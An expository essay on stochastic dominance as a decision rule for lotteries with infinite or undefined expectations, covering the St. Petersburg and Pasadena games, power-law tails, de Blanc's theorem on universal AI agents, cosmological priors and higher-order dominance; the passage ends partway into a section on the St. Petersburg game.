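# Stochastic dominance as a decision rule when utilities are unbounded and heavy-tailed

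## Lotteries that have no finite expected value

Decision theory's standard advice for choosing under uncertainty is to take the option whose possible outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by probability. This works only if the average exists. Some options have possible outcomes so extreme that the average is infinite, and others have no well-defined average.

Stochastic dominance is a way to compare options without averaging their outcomes. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of goodness, and more likely to reach some level. Few decision theorists object to ruling out dominated options. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, went further and proposed dominance as a general theory of choice under uncertainty. Much of the interest of that proposal comes from options for which the standard advice to maximize expected value fails.

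### Payoffs, lotteries and expectations

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is on the agent's own scale, which here has no upper or lower limit. A lottery (many authors write "prospect" or "gamble") is a probability distribution over payoffs. The cumulative distribution function F(t) of a lottery X is the probability that the payoff is t or less. The survival function, P(X > t) = 1 − F(t), is the probability that the payoff is more than t. Either function describes the lottery completely.

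The expectation of a lottery is the probability-weighted sum of its payoffs, or the corresponding integral when the payoffs are continuous. A ticket that pays 100 with probability 0.3 and otherwise costs 10 has expectation 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 10 = 23. For lotteries that never pay less than zero, the expectation also equals the area under the survival function from zero upwards, a standard identity given in *Economic Networks* (Stachurski and Sargent, 2022). Whether the expectation is finite therefore depends on how fast the probability of a payoff above x falls as x grows.

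Expected utility theory, in the account of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), has three parts: a utility function u that assigns a real number to each outcome, a probability function, and the norm that an agent should prefer the option with the higher expectation of u. Its mathematical support comes from representation theorems, of which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's (1944) is the classic. Take an agent whose preferences among lotteries satisfy four axioms:

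- Completeness: the agent ranks any two lotteries, or counts them as equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

The theorem is that there is then a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expectation of u. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which differ in the same way between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

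The theorem therefore fixes the ratios of differences in utility, but it does not make u equal to the payoff. An agent for whom they are equal is risk-neutral, but an agent whose u flattens out as payoffs grow can also satisfy the axioms. Lotteries with infinitely many possible payoffs are a further difficulty. Goodsell (2025), in *Symmetries of Value*, assumes expected-utility comparisons only for lotteries with finitely many outcomes, and drops the general continuity axiom. The oldest example in the field shows why one might do this.

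### An infinite expectation: the St. Petersburg game

Toss a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss k, the payoff is 2^k, so the game pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible outcome contributes 2^k × 2^−k = 1 to the expectation, and there are infinitely many of them:

1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

Strictly, a sum like this has no value, and calling it infinite is a convention, which Tarsney also adopts. Every payoff in the game is finite. Three plays in four yield 4 or less, and only one in 512 yields more than 1,000. Yet an agent that maximises expectation should give up any finite payoff, however large, for a single play.

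Nicolaus Bernoulli posed the problem in 1713 with prizes in coins. In 1738 his cousin Daniel Bernoulli suggested that the value of money grows only with its logarithm. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the player's other wealth, a prize of 2^k dollars is worth k, and the game is worth 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + … = 2, the same as a sure 4 dollars. But if the prizes are raised to 2^(2^k) dollars (4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on), the logarithm of each prize is 2^k, so the sum is infinite again. *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the modern version therefore states the prizes directly in units of value instead of money.

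There is a decent argument that the infinite total is not an accident of how mathematicians treat endless sums. Suppose the game ends with nothing paid if no heads has come up by toss 10. Its expectation is then exactly 10, and with a cutoff at toss 1,000 it is 1,000. The full game is never worse than any shortened one and sometimes better, so it should be worth more than every finite number. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Harris Nover argued in this way for accepting this strange conclusion.

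Continuity then fails. Consider a sure 0, a sure 1 and the St. Petersburg game. Continuity requires a probability p at which a p chance of the game, and otherwise 0, is exactly as good as the sure 1. But the mixture is worth 0 at p = 0 and has infinite expected value at any p above 0, so no such p exists. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) make the related point that people with such preferences cannot assign the game any value that an outcome could have.

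### Power-law tails

The St. Petersburg game belongs to a large family. A lottery is heavy-tailed when the probabilities of extreme payoffs shrink more slowly than exponentially. Heavy tails alone do not make an expectation infinite; the lognormal distribution, whose logarithm follows the bell curve, has heavy tails and a finite mean. The dangerous cases are mostly power laws. A lottery has a power-law tail with exponent α if, for large t, its survival function is close to

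P(X > t) = c / t^α

for some positive constant c. The smaller α is, the fatter the tail.

The simplest example is the Pareto distribution with a minimum payoff of 1, for which P(X > t) = 1/t^α once t is at least 1. The mean is the area under this curve, which is 1 (from the stretch between 0 and 1) plus the integral of 1/t^α from 1 upwards. If α is greater than 1, the total is α/(α − 1). If α equals 1, the area up to a point T is 1 + ln T, which grows without limit, and for smaller α it grows faster. Only the behaviour at large t decides whether the area is finite, so any power-law tail has an infinite mean if its exponent is 1 or less, and a finite mean otherwise.

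The table gives the mean of this Pareto lottery if every payoff above a cap counts as equal to the cap.

| Exponent α | Cap of 1,000 | Cap of 1 million | Cap of 1 billion | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 5.99 | 8.49 | 9.74 | 11 |
| 1 | 7.91 | 14.8 | 21.7 | infinite |
| 0.5 | 62.2 | 1,999 | 63,245 | infinite |

The cap hardly affects the lottery's expected value when α = 2, but almost entirely determines it when α = 0.5. In the second case, an agent would have to know the cap before it could say anything about the lottery's worth.

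These distributions are not exotic. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, point out that if U is a number drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, its reciprocal 1/U has an infinite mean. (It is the Pareto lottery with α = 1.) The St. Petersburg game sits on the same boundary, though its survival function moves in steps and so fits the formula only roughly: from t = 2 onwards, P(X > t) stays between 1/t and 2/t. Any finite run of plays has a finite average, of course. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* describes the symptom one would see instead: repeat the run many times, and its average will often be modest but must occasionally be enormous. (The exponent there belongs to the density, which makes it larger by one, so the critical value is 2.)

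### Undefined expectations: the Pasadena game and the Cauchy distribution

A lottery without a finite expected value has either an infinite expectation or none at all. *Decision theory without finite standard expected value* (Vallentyne and Lauwers, 2014) distinguishes these cases by adding up the lottery's probability-weighted gains and losses separately. If both totals are finite, the expectation is their difference. If only one is infinite, the expectation is infinite, positive for gains and negative for losses. If both are infinite, the expectation is undefined because the overall sum depends on the order of addition.

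Nover and Hájek's Pasadena game, from 2004, fails the test. The coin is the same as before. If the first heads comes on an odd-numbered toss k, the player wins 2^k/k; if k is even, the player loses 2^k/k. So the payoffs run 2, −2, 8/3, −4, 32/5 and so on. Multiplying by the probabilities and adding in the order of the tosses gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − … = ln 2, or about 0.69.

Now take the same terms, but let two losses follow each gain:

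1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − …

If two losses follow each gain, combining the gain with the first loss gives 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which is half the original series, or about 0.35. Taking two gains for each loss gives 1.5 ln 2, about 1.04. Both orders use all the original terms, unchanged. Bernhard Riemann proved that the terms can be ordered to produce any total, including plus or minus infinity.

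The tosses happen in an order, but the definition of expectation gives no reason to privilege that order or any other. Nover and Hájek answered the objection that the order of the tosses should count by imagining that someone writes each possible result and its payoff on a separate card, drops the stack and picks the cards up in a different order. The game is unchanged, and it is hard to see why its value should depend on the order of the cards. This doesn't prove that no order is special, and some later theories do privilege one.

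The Cauchy distribution, which decision theorists also call the Agnesi game, has the same defect without any series to rearrange. Its payoff can be any real number x, with probability density

p(x) = 1 / (π(1 + x²)).

*Decision theory meets the Witch of Agnesi* (Alexander 2012) brought the Cauchy distribution to the attention of decision theorists. Its density looks much like a bell curve, symmetric about zero, with half of its probability between −1 and 1. Despite this symmetry, its expected value is undefined because its tails have exponent 1. Gains up to a limit T contribute ln(1 + T²)/(2π), which grows without bound as T increases, and losses contribute the same amount with the opposite sign. Cutting the distribution off at −T and T gives zero for every T, but cutting it off at −T and 2T gives a value that approaches (ln 2)/π, about 0.22, as T grows. Repeated play doesn't settle the matter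 either, because the average of a million independent draws has the same Cauchy distribution as a single draw.

### What goes wrong in a choice

Lotteries with infinite expected value tie even when one is clearly better. The Petrograd game, named by the philosopher Mark Colyvan, pays 1 more than the St. Petersburg game whatever the coin does. Both expectations are infinite, so an agent that compares only expectations must be indifferent between the games. Ord (2025) observes in *Evaluating the Infinite* that the St. Petersburg game also ties with a half chance of playing it and with a version in which every payoff is doubled.

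If a lottery's expected value is undefined, the expectation rule neither ranks it above or below another option nor counts the two as equal. The rule therefore cannot compare the Pasadena game with a sure gain of 1, a sure loss of a billion, or the Altadena game, which pays 1 more than the Pasadena game in every case. Wilkinson notes in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the rule does not even count such a lottery as equally good as itself.

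The standard axioms do not determine values for these lotteries. Hajek and Nover's *Complex Expectations* reports Terrence Fine's result that any finite values for the St. Petersburg, Pasadena and Altadena games are consistent with them. One could value St. Petersburg at 3, even though the version that stops at toss 10 is worth 10, or value Pasadena above Altadena. Ruling out such valuations requires a further principle, and dominance is the obvious candidate.

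Any positive probability of a lottery with an undefined expectation, however small, makes the expectation of the whole option undefined. Suppose an option yields 100, except for a one-in-a-billion chance that the agent plays the Pasadena game instead. The option's expected gains then include a billionth of 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …, which is infinite, and its expected losses are infinite for the same reason. The option's other outcomes cannot make the expectation defined, since they only add to these two infinite totals. If every option open to an agent carries such a chance, the expectation rule cannot rank any of them.

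Infinite expectations spread in a similar way. Richard Jeffrey dismissed the St. Petersburg game by arguing that anyone who offers it is a liar, because nobody has a bank that large. Hájek and Michael Smithson reply that the agent would need to be certain of the lie, because any positive credence that the offer is genuine gives it an infinite expectation (or an undefined one, if the rest of the option has infinite expected losses).

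### Long shots, and four ways to respond

Even when payoffs are finite, maximising expected utility on an unbounded scale implies fanaticism, the view that for any sure good and any positive probability, however small, some payoff is large enough to make the gamble better. For example, a probability p of any payoff above 1,000/p is better than a sure 1,000.

In Pascal's mugging, someone demands a small payment by promising an enormous reward or threatening an enormous harm, with only a tiny probability of delivering it. If the mugger can increase the stated payoff faster than the probability the victim assigns to it falls, a victim who maximises expected value eventually pays.

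There are four main responses to lotteries with no finite expected value. Under the dominance-only rule, an agent may choose any option that no other available option dominates. A bounded utility function increases with the payoff but stays between two finite limits, and the agent maximises its expectation. Truncation means ignoring outcomes below some probability, cutting off a lottery's tails or capping its payoffs before taking the expectation. Extended expected value keeps the payoffs unchanged and adds principles for ranking lotteries whose expectations are infinite or undefined.

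These responses can be compared on four tests. The first two are how they handle fanaticism and Pascal's mugging. The third is exploitability, meaning whether a series of offers, each acceptable to an agent that follows the rule, could leave the agent worse off than if it had chosen differently. The fourth is tractability, meaning whether an agent with limited data and computing power could apply the rule at all.

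## Why an agent might face such lotteries

An agent could ignore the Pasadena game only if it were certain it would never face one. Arguments from the theory of computation, the distant future and the size of the universe suggest that an agent with unbounded payoffs cannot be that certain. The argument from computation is a theorem, but it is about a very idealised agent. The other two rest on models and priors that one can reasonably doubt.

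### Short programs with enormous payoffs

The theorem comes from de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*. An agent and its environment take turns: the agent acts, and the environment returns a perception. The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it spreads its credence over many candidates, each of which is a rule that turns the agent's actions so far into the next perception. Its utility function assigns a number to every endless sequence of perceptions. De Blanc's main assumptions are these:

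- The agent gives positive probability to every environment that a computer program could generate.
- Some computable function takes the program for an environment and returns a positive lower bound on that environment's probability.
- The utility function is computably unbounded from above. That is, a program can look at some finite strings of perceptions and certify that utility will be at least a certain number whatever follows, and these certified numbers have no upper limit, even among futures that fit what the agent has already seen.

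The expected utility of every policy is therefore either infinite or undefined. It is undefined if utility is also computably unbounded from below.

To see roughly why, suppose that an agent's perceptions are whole numbers on a screen and its utility equals the next number to appear. A program that displays a tower of a thousand 10s, each the exponent of the one below, is barely longer than one that displays 10. An agent that gives more weight to shorter programs will therefore consider the tower a little less probable than 10, but the tower's utility is incomparably greater.

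To make this precise, list all programs in some order, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs before halting. No computable function f is an upper bound for B. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program that computes its own position m in the list, then computes f(m) and outputs a larger number, so B(m) is greater than f(m). A small refinement of this argument shows that B(n) exceeds f(n) for infinitely many n.

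Each program that outputs a number can be converted into an environment. The environment first reproduces everything the agent has seen so far. Then, whatever the agent does, it shows a string of perceptions that guarantees utility of at least that number. A computer can find such a string by searching, so the conversion is computable, and so is a lower bound on each environment's probability. Let f(n) be the reciprocal of the smallest bound among the first n environments. For infinitely many n, B(n) is greater than f(n), and then one of these environments has utility of at least B(n) and probability of at least 1/f(n), so it contributes more than 1 to the expectation. Infinitely many environments contribute this much, so the agent's expected gains are infinite.

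More evidence doesn't help, because these environments fit all the evidence so far, and updating on it can only raise their probabilities. A more sceptical prior doesn't help either, provided it has a computable lower bound. In de Blanc's example, the weight halves with each program in the list, so the thousandth starts with weight 2^−1000, and the theorem still holds.

De Blanc thinks the theorem's most questionable assumption is that utility depends only on perceptions, which he compares to caring about one's perception of one's family rather than the family itself. Without this assumption, the theorem no longer applies, but expected utility is still not guaranteed to be finite. He also suggests considering fewer environments or bounding the utility function, and calls the latter perhaps the simplest approach.

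His remaining suggestion is an unbounded utility function that no program can compute. His example is the Kolmogorov complexity of the perceptions, which is the length of the shortest program that generates them. Under his sample prior this has a finite expectation, because complexity grows only about as fast as the logarithm of a program's place in the list. The choice of prior matters a lot, though. If the weight halves with each extra bit of program length, which is closer to what theorists of universal agents usually assume, the expectation is infinite after all. (Consider only environments that spell out a whole number n. Their contributions shrink no faster than a multiple of 1/(n ln n), and the sum of those terms diverges.)

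A commenter in the forum discussion *you can’t have both unbounded utility functions, and meaningful expected utility comparisons* similarly proposed letting utility grow slowly enough relative to the prior that no belief the agent could reach would give it a divergent expectation. The reply was that in Leonard Savage's version of decision theory, any function from states of the world to outcomes counts as an action, so someone can always construct a St. Petersburg game for an unbounded utility function. That is true, but being able to construct such an action on paper doesn't mean the agent has it as an option. Such an agent could still make its actual choices, though its utility function would have to be tailored to its prior and it would be unable to rank some hypothetical options.

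### The total value of the distant future

Wilkinson argues that people who care about the total value of the future already face lotteries with undefined expectations. In the simplest version of the argument, someone might someday toss a coin and bring about good or bad events on the scale of the Pasadena game. It would be overconfident to give this zero probability, and any higher probability makes the expected total value undefined.

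Wilkinson doesn't think this version is decisive. On some theories of evidence, probabilities should take account of everything one knows, and perhaps one knows that nobody will ever play the game, since it may violate a physical law. Or one might reason that people will play only finitely many of the infinitely many possible games, so this one will not be among them. Besides, keeping an open mind about outcomes does not require keeping an open mind about every probability distribution. However good a future one considers, one can give some probability to the actual future being better and still have a finite expectation, as with a Pareto lottery whose exponent is 2.

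His second version is a model of what happens after a time t, which is late enough that we now have almost no specific evidence about what follows. That time could be a thousand or a billion years from now. Life may survive until t, and by then it may live in clusters, such as groups of galaxies, that the expansion of the universe has carried too far apart to affect one another. Each year, each cluster has some chance of dying out and some chance of founding another, independently of the rest, and founding is at least as likely as dying out. Total value is proportional to the number of cluster-years, which is the sum of all the clusters' lifetimes. The average cluster-year is equally likely to be good or bad, and by the same amount either way.

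This is a birth-and-death process, a standard model of population growth. If each cluster founds new ones at rate λ and dies out at rate μ, the probability density of a total value v is

p(v) = √(μ/λ) × I₁(2|v|√(λμ)) / (2|v| e^(|v|(λ+μ))),

where I₁ is a modified Bessel function. Wilkinson replaces this with a simpler lottery, the Aquila game, which he takes to have the same important properties:

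p(v) = a / (b + |v|^1.5), for positive constants a and b.

The probability of a total beyond ±x then shrinks like 1/√x. The expectation is undefined because the tail exponent is 1/2 for both gains and losses, which is below the critical value of 1. If the two rates are equal and life starts from one cluster, the chance of a total above 100 average cluster lifetimes is about 6%. The chance of a total above a million, a threshold 10,000 times larger, is only 100 times smaller, at about 0.06%.

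The match with the Aquila game is less general than Wilkinson suggests. For large |v| the Bessel formula behaves like e^(−|v|(√λ−√μ)²) / |v|^1.5, which is a power law only if the founding rate λ equals the dying-out rate μ. If λ is greater than μ, finite totals have exponentially thin tails and a combined probability of μ/λ. Otherwise life never ends and the total is infinite, and Wilkinson sets infinite payoffs aside.

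Uncertainty about the rates has much the same effect as an exact tie between them, which would be a remarkable coincidence. If clusters die out faster than they found new ones, and the difference between the rates is g, the expected number of cluster-years is 1/g. For someone who spreads credence evenly over small values of g, down to zero, the average of 1/g is infinite. Once cluster-years can be good or bad, the expected value is undefined again. This result doesn't hold for someone whose credence falls quickly enough as g approaches zero.

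Physics raises a more serious objection. The expansion that isolates the clusters also limits how much matter their inhabitants can ever reach, so a model with unlimited growth needs a way around that limit. Wilkinson mentions the possibility of creating new universes. Tarsney thinks that, speculative physics aside, the speed of light and the eventual heat death of the universe set fairly hard limits on how large civilisations grow and how long they last. Wilkinson replies that nobody knows that such growth is impossible. He responds similarly to the objection that a single disaster might destroy every cluster at once, saying that the agent should give some credence to such a disaster being physically impossible. He agrees that the model's even odds of good and bad futures are unrealistic. But making good futures more likely only changes the relative weight of the two tails, and the expectation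 remains undefined as long as neither weight is zero.

### The size of the universe

Tarsney's argument concerns value that exists or will exist regardless of what the agent does. If payoffs include the welfare of every being in the universe, an agent who is uncertain how many galaxies there are is also uncertain about payoffs, and nobody has established an upper limit on the number of galaxies.

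Tarsney gets a probability distribution from a prior used in cosmology. The curvature parameter Ω_K measures how far space departs from flatness. Closed space curves back on itself like the surface of a sphere and has a finite volume. Flat space and open space, which curves the other way, are infinite in the simplest models. Under the "astronomer's prior" in *How flat can you get?* (Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk, 2009), all sizes of Ω_K between 0 and 1 are equally likely, given that space is closed.

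The heavy tail comes from converting curvature into volume. The radius of curvature is proportional to 1/√|Ω_K|, and volume to the cube of the radius, so V is proportional to |Ω_K|^−1.5. A volume greater than V therefore requires a curvature below some multiple of V^(−2/3), and under a uniform prior the probability of this is itself proportional to V^(−2/3). Writing V₀ for the smallest volume the prior allows,

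P(volume > V) = (V₀/V)^(2/3), with a density proportional to V^(−5/3).

This is a Pareto lottery with α = 2/3. A universe a thousand times larger is only a hundred times less likely, and the expected volume is infinite. If the number of beings and their average welfare do not shrink too fast as the universe grows, and the average could be positive or negative, then total welfare has no defined expectation. (Tarsney needs much less than this. His interest is in what uncertainty about the background does to comparisons by dominance, and for that purpose the tails need only be at least as heavy as exponential.)

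The significance of the infinite expectation is less clear. Vardanyan and colleagues group all curvatures smaller than 10^−5 with exact flatness, because no observation could tell them apart. With that cutoff, the expected volume is finite, at about 630 times V₀. Lowering the cutoff to 10^−7 makes it ten times larger. So the infinite expectation comes entirely from universes that nobody could distinguish from a flat one. Tarsney regards the cutoff as an artefact of how the cosmologists sorted their models. That seems right, but it means that the prior alone determines how probability is distributed among those universes.

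New data cannot thin the tail, for the same reason. They can change the probability that space is closed, but if it is closed, the tail exponent is still 2/3. The most recent combination of a large galaxy survey with the cosmic microwave background, in *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026), gives Ω_K = 0.0021 ± 0.0011. By the usual convention, a positive value means open space, but the result is still consistent with flatness, and so with a very slightly closed universe. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (2026) points out that earlier microwave data from the Planck satellite alone suggested the opposite sign.

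However, the probability that space is closed may be small. Vardanyan and colleagues put the chance of an infinite universe between 67% and 98%. The 67% is hardly a finding, since they began by giving closed, flat and open space a probability of one third each, but the 98% comes from the astronomer's prior itself. Total welfare in an infinite universe may be infinite or have no definite value, and in either case the problem arises before anyone calculates an expectation. Tarsney admits he has little to say about this case, except that it is at least as serious a problem for expected value as for dominance.

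An agent can also avoid this argument by excluding from its payoffs anything it cannot affect. This would not work against Wilkinson's model, which already includes only the part of the future that present actions might influence.

### Must the agent give these models any credence?

Tarsney's more general argument does not depend on the details of any one model. Suppose an agent has credence ε in a model on which P(X > t) = c/t^α for large t. Its overall probability of a payoff above t is then at least εc/t^α, whatever else it believes. A credence of one in a trillion makes the tail a trillion times thinner but leaves the exponent unchanged. If α is 1 or less, any nonzero credence in the model makes expected gains infinite.

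In another forum discussion, *What do you think about the St Petersburg problem now?*, one participant objected that distributions with finite expectations could explain all the evidence anyone could ever gather. This seems correct, because any finite set of observations fits a power law that stops somewhere beyond the largest of them. Someone replied with a brief version of Tarsney's argument, asking how anyone could be completely certain that there isn't a small chance of a St. Petersburg lottery mixed in. The objector answered that this might prove too much.

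That answer has some merit. By the same reasoning, an agent should give some credence to outcomes of infinite value, yet Wilkinson sets these aside partly because a person might think them impossible and give them probability zero. If zero is acceptable there, it is not obvious why it should be unacceptable for a speculative model of endless growth. But a Bayesian agent that starts with zero credence in a hypothesis can never come to believe it, whatever it learns, which is a serious drawback for an agent that is supposed to learn about physics. Ruling out the Pasadena game, which has nothing in its favour except that someone can describe it, would be more comfortable than ruling out every heavy-tailed model of the cosmos.

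McCutcheon (2021), in *How to co-exist with nonexistent expectations*, uses an appeal to small credences to support the opposite conclusion. Suppose an agent gives some positive probability to the theory that the expected utility of possible gambles has a uniform bound, and suppose that only a limited amount of utility can accrue in a fixed amount of time. McCutcheon shows that standard anthropic reasoning, which takes account of the conditions under which an observer could have the evidence it has, then places upper and lower bounds on the expected values of gambles advertised as having none. This holds even if there is a positive probability that someone who advertises infinite expected utility runs the gamble faithfully. For anyone who accepts both premises and the anthropic reasoning, the argument is a good answer to a stranger who offers a gamble on coin tosses. It is less clear whether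 the argument helps with uncertainty about the size of the universe, where nobody is advertising a gamble.

### Idealised agents and built systems

De Blanc's theorem does not apply to the standard form of AIXI, the best-known idealised agent. Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000. It gives weight to all computable environments and maximises its expected total reward. But that total is bounded, because each reward comes from a finite set and the discount factors applied to later rewards have a finite sum. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99 per step, for example, the total cannot exceed 100. Both conditions matter, because discounting alone would not bound the total if a single reward could be arbitrarily large.

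In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to a much wider class of utility functions, which need not involve rewards. These functions must be continuous, which means roughly that two histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. The agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, so the space of histories is compact. Wyeth and Hutter use compactness and continuity to prove that an optimal policy exists. But a continuous function on a compact space is bounded, so de Blanc's theorem does not apply to this more general agent either.

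Bounding the rewards alone would not have guaranteed them a best policy. In one of their examples, an agent receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it first takes a certain action. No reward exceeds 1, yet there is no best policy, because waiting one more step is always better.

None of this directly describes systems anyone has built. No real system weighs every computable environment, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) counts the assumption of unlimited computing power as a serious drawback of the classical picture of agents as utility maximisers. Real reinforcement learners work with finite numbers over finite runs, so the totals they train on have finite expectations. Wyeth and Hutter note that the main method for training frontier models is next-token prediction, though reinforcement learning still plays an important role.

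Bounded rewards in training do not determine what a system pursues after training. According to *Math for AI safety*, a theory that could predict a system's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance, but it has not yet been developed. Without such a theory, there is little basis for saying whether any current system has unbounded payoffs. A user's request can also raise the problem. If someone asks a system to rank policies by their expected effect on total welfare over all future time, it faces the difficulties in Wilkinson's model whatever rewards it was trained on.

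## What first- and higher-order dominance say about heavy tails

In symbols, lottery A first-order dominates lottery B if

P(A ≥ t) ≥ P(B ≥ t) for every payoff level t, and P(A ≥ t) > P(B ≥ t) for at least one.

On a graph, A's survival function is never below B's and is somewhere above it.

Tarsney gives an example with two tickets on a toss of a fair coin. The Heads ticket pays 1 on heads, the Tails ticket pays 2 on tails, and each pays nothing otherwise. Both are certain to pay at least 0 and have a 1/2 probability of paying at least 1. Only the Tails ticket can pay 2, so it stochastically dominates the Heads ticket, even though the Heads ticket pays more if the coin lands heads.

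This comparison depends only on the order of the payoffs. The Tails ticket would still dominate if it paid 2,000 or 1.01 instead of 2, and applying any increasing function to all the payoffs leaves every dominance relation unchanged. So dominance also works for outcomes that can be ranked but not measured. Suppose one option gives a 0.3 chance of the worst of three ranked outcomes and a 0.7 chance of the middle one, while a second option gives a 0.3 chance of the best and a 0.7 chance of the middle one. The second option dominates, even though we can't calculate an expectation for either.

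Adding a small chance of a gamble with an undefined expectation makes a prospect's expectation undefined, but it preserves first-order dominance. Suppose A dominates B, and give each a one-in-a-billion chance of turning into the Pasadena game. Both expectations become undefined. But each new survival function is the old one multiplied by one minus a billionth, plus the same small term for the Pasadena game, so A still dominates B.

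### The case against dominated options

The main argument for rejecting dominated options combines two simpler principles, which Russell calls Dominance and Stochasticism in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*. Dominance is the principle that if A is certain to turn out at least as well as B, A is at least as good. Stochasticism is the principle that two lotteries with the same probabilities of the same outcomes are equally good. If we change the Tails ticket so that it pays 2 on heads and nothing on tails, its probabilities stay the same, so by Stochasticism it is exactly as good as before. But it now pays at least as much as the Heads ticket however the coin lands, so by Dominance it is at least as good as the Heads ticket.

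The same rearrangement works for any two lotteries whose payoffs are real numbers. If a single number U is drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and each lottery pays its U-quantile (roughly, the payoff it has probability U of not exceeding), each lottery keeps its original distribution. If A dominates B, A's quantile is at least as high as B's for every U, so A is certain to pay at least as much. Heavy tails make no difference, because every quantile is finite even when the average of the quantiles is not.

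Tarsney also argues, more informally, that whatever makes B attractive, an agent that chooses A is at least as likely to get something at least that good, so it is hard to see what reason anyone could have for choosing B. Tarsney knows of no widely discussed theory of rational choice that permits choosing dominated options. Causal and evidential decision theorists sometimes disagree about which probabilities matter, but both reject options that are dominated on the probabilities they favour. The original version of prospect theory, which describes how people actually choose, did permit such choices, and a later version replaced it largely for that reason.

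Not quite everyone agrees. In *Difference Minimizing Theory*, Meacham considers Stochasticism and the ban on dominated options about as obvious as principles of rationality get, but he lists several philosophers who have argued against them on the basis of lotteries without finite expectations.

A dominates B if and only if every bounded, strictly increasing utility function gives A a higher expected utility than B. Dominance implies the higher expected utility because the utility of A's quantile is then at least that of B's for every U, and greater for some range of U. Expected utility is the average over U, which exists for both A and B because the utilities are bounded, so A's is higher.

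Dominance is also necessary. If A does not dominate B and their distributions differ, there is some level t that B is more likely than A to reach. A utility function that equals 0 below t and 1 from t upwards has an expectation equal to the probability of reaching t, so it ranks B above A. This function is flat on both sides of t, but adding a small enough multiple of a bounded, strictly increasing function, such as the arctangent, makes it strictly increasing without changing the ranking.

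In *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2019) define A as first-order dominating B if every increasing function with well-defined expectations, bounded or not, has at least as high an expectation under A as under B. Using only bounded functions gives the same relation, because step functions are enough to establish it. So if A dominates B, agents with very different attitudes to risk will all choose A. If neither dominates and the distributions differ, some bounded utility functions give A the higher expected utility and others give B the higher expected utility.

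### Higher orders and the lower tail

First-order dominance fails to rank some options even when the choice seems easy. For example, it does not rank a sure 10 above an even chance of 0 or 11, because only the gamble can pay 11. Higher orders of dominance rank more pairs because they require fewer utility functions to agree.

*Higher order measures of risk and stochastic dominance* (2024) defines them by shortfalls. Write (x − A)+ for the amount by which A falls short of x, which is zero if A reaches x. Then A dominates B at order n if the two distributions differ and

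E[(x − A)+^(n−1)] ≤ E[(x − B)+^(n−1)] for every x.

When n = 1, the exponent is zero and the expression is the probability of a payoff of x or less, so this is first-order dominance again. When n = 2, it is the average shortfall below x, which equals the area under the cumulative distribution function up to x. Each further order integrates once more. The sure 10 dominates the gamble at second order. For example, below a target of 10, the sure 10 has no shortfall and the gamble has an average shortfall of 5. Below a target of 20, the shortfall is 10 for the sure 10 and averages 14.5 for the gamble.

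If both means are finite, one distribution second-order dominates another exactly when every risk-averse agent, meaning one with an increasing, concave utility function, weakly prefers it. *The reference interval in higher-order stochastic dominance* (2024) links third-order dominance to prudence and fourth-order dominance to temperance. A prudent agent who must bear an extra risk would rather do so when otherwise better off, and a temperate agent prefers to keep two independent risks apart. Some definitions, including the one in *Prudence and higher-order risk attitudes in the rank-dependent utility model* (2024), add conditions at an upper limit on payoffs, but payoffs here have no such limit.

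These definitions again need averages, though only of losses. If the probability of a loss greater than t shrinks like c/t^α, then the average of the shortfall to the power n − 1 is finite only if n − 1 is less than α. When α is 1.5, second-order dominance works but third-order dominance does not. A Cauchy lottery has α = 1 and Wilkinson's Aquila game has α = 1/2, so both fail at second order. The Pasadena game fails there too, because its expected losses are infinite.

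Second-order dominance can rank Cauchy lotteries badly. A Cauchy lottery has an infinite average shortfall below every target, and adding a billion to each payoff leaves those shortfalls infinite. If the definition allows infinite values, the original lottery and the improved one therefore second-order dominate each other. A sure loss of a billion also dominates both, since its shortfalls are finite. An agent with a concave utility function on an unbounded scale has no good way to avoid this, because its utility falls at least in proportion to the size of large losses, which makes the expected utility of a Cauchy lottery minus infinity or undefined.

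A result in Côté and Wang (2025), *On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean*, suggests that requiring finite expectations replaces one problem with another. They study the convex order, which ranks lotteries by how spread out they are, using the expectations of convex functions. Some textbooks include every convex function whose expectations are well defined, even if infinite, while others include only those with finite expectations. The two definitions agree for lotteries with finite means but not in general. Under both, a Cauchy lottery X and its double 2X each count as no more spread out than the other, although 2X is more spread out.

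Côté and Wang also show that the finite version of the order is not transitive. Their example carries over to second-order dominance. The only increasing concave functions with a finite expectation under a Cauchy lottery are constant. The finite version would therefore rank a sure 0 at least as high as the Cauchy lottery, and the Cauchy lottery at least as high as a sure 1, even though a sure 0 is worse than a sure 1.

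### Why no sure payoff dominates the St. Petersburg game

The St. Petersburg game never pays less than 2, so all of its shortfalls are finite and every order of dominance is well defined. But no sure payoff is high enough to dominate the game at second order, even though second-order dominance considers only cautious agents.

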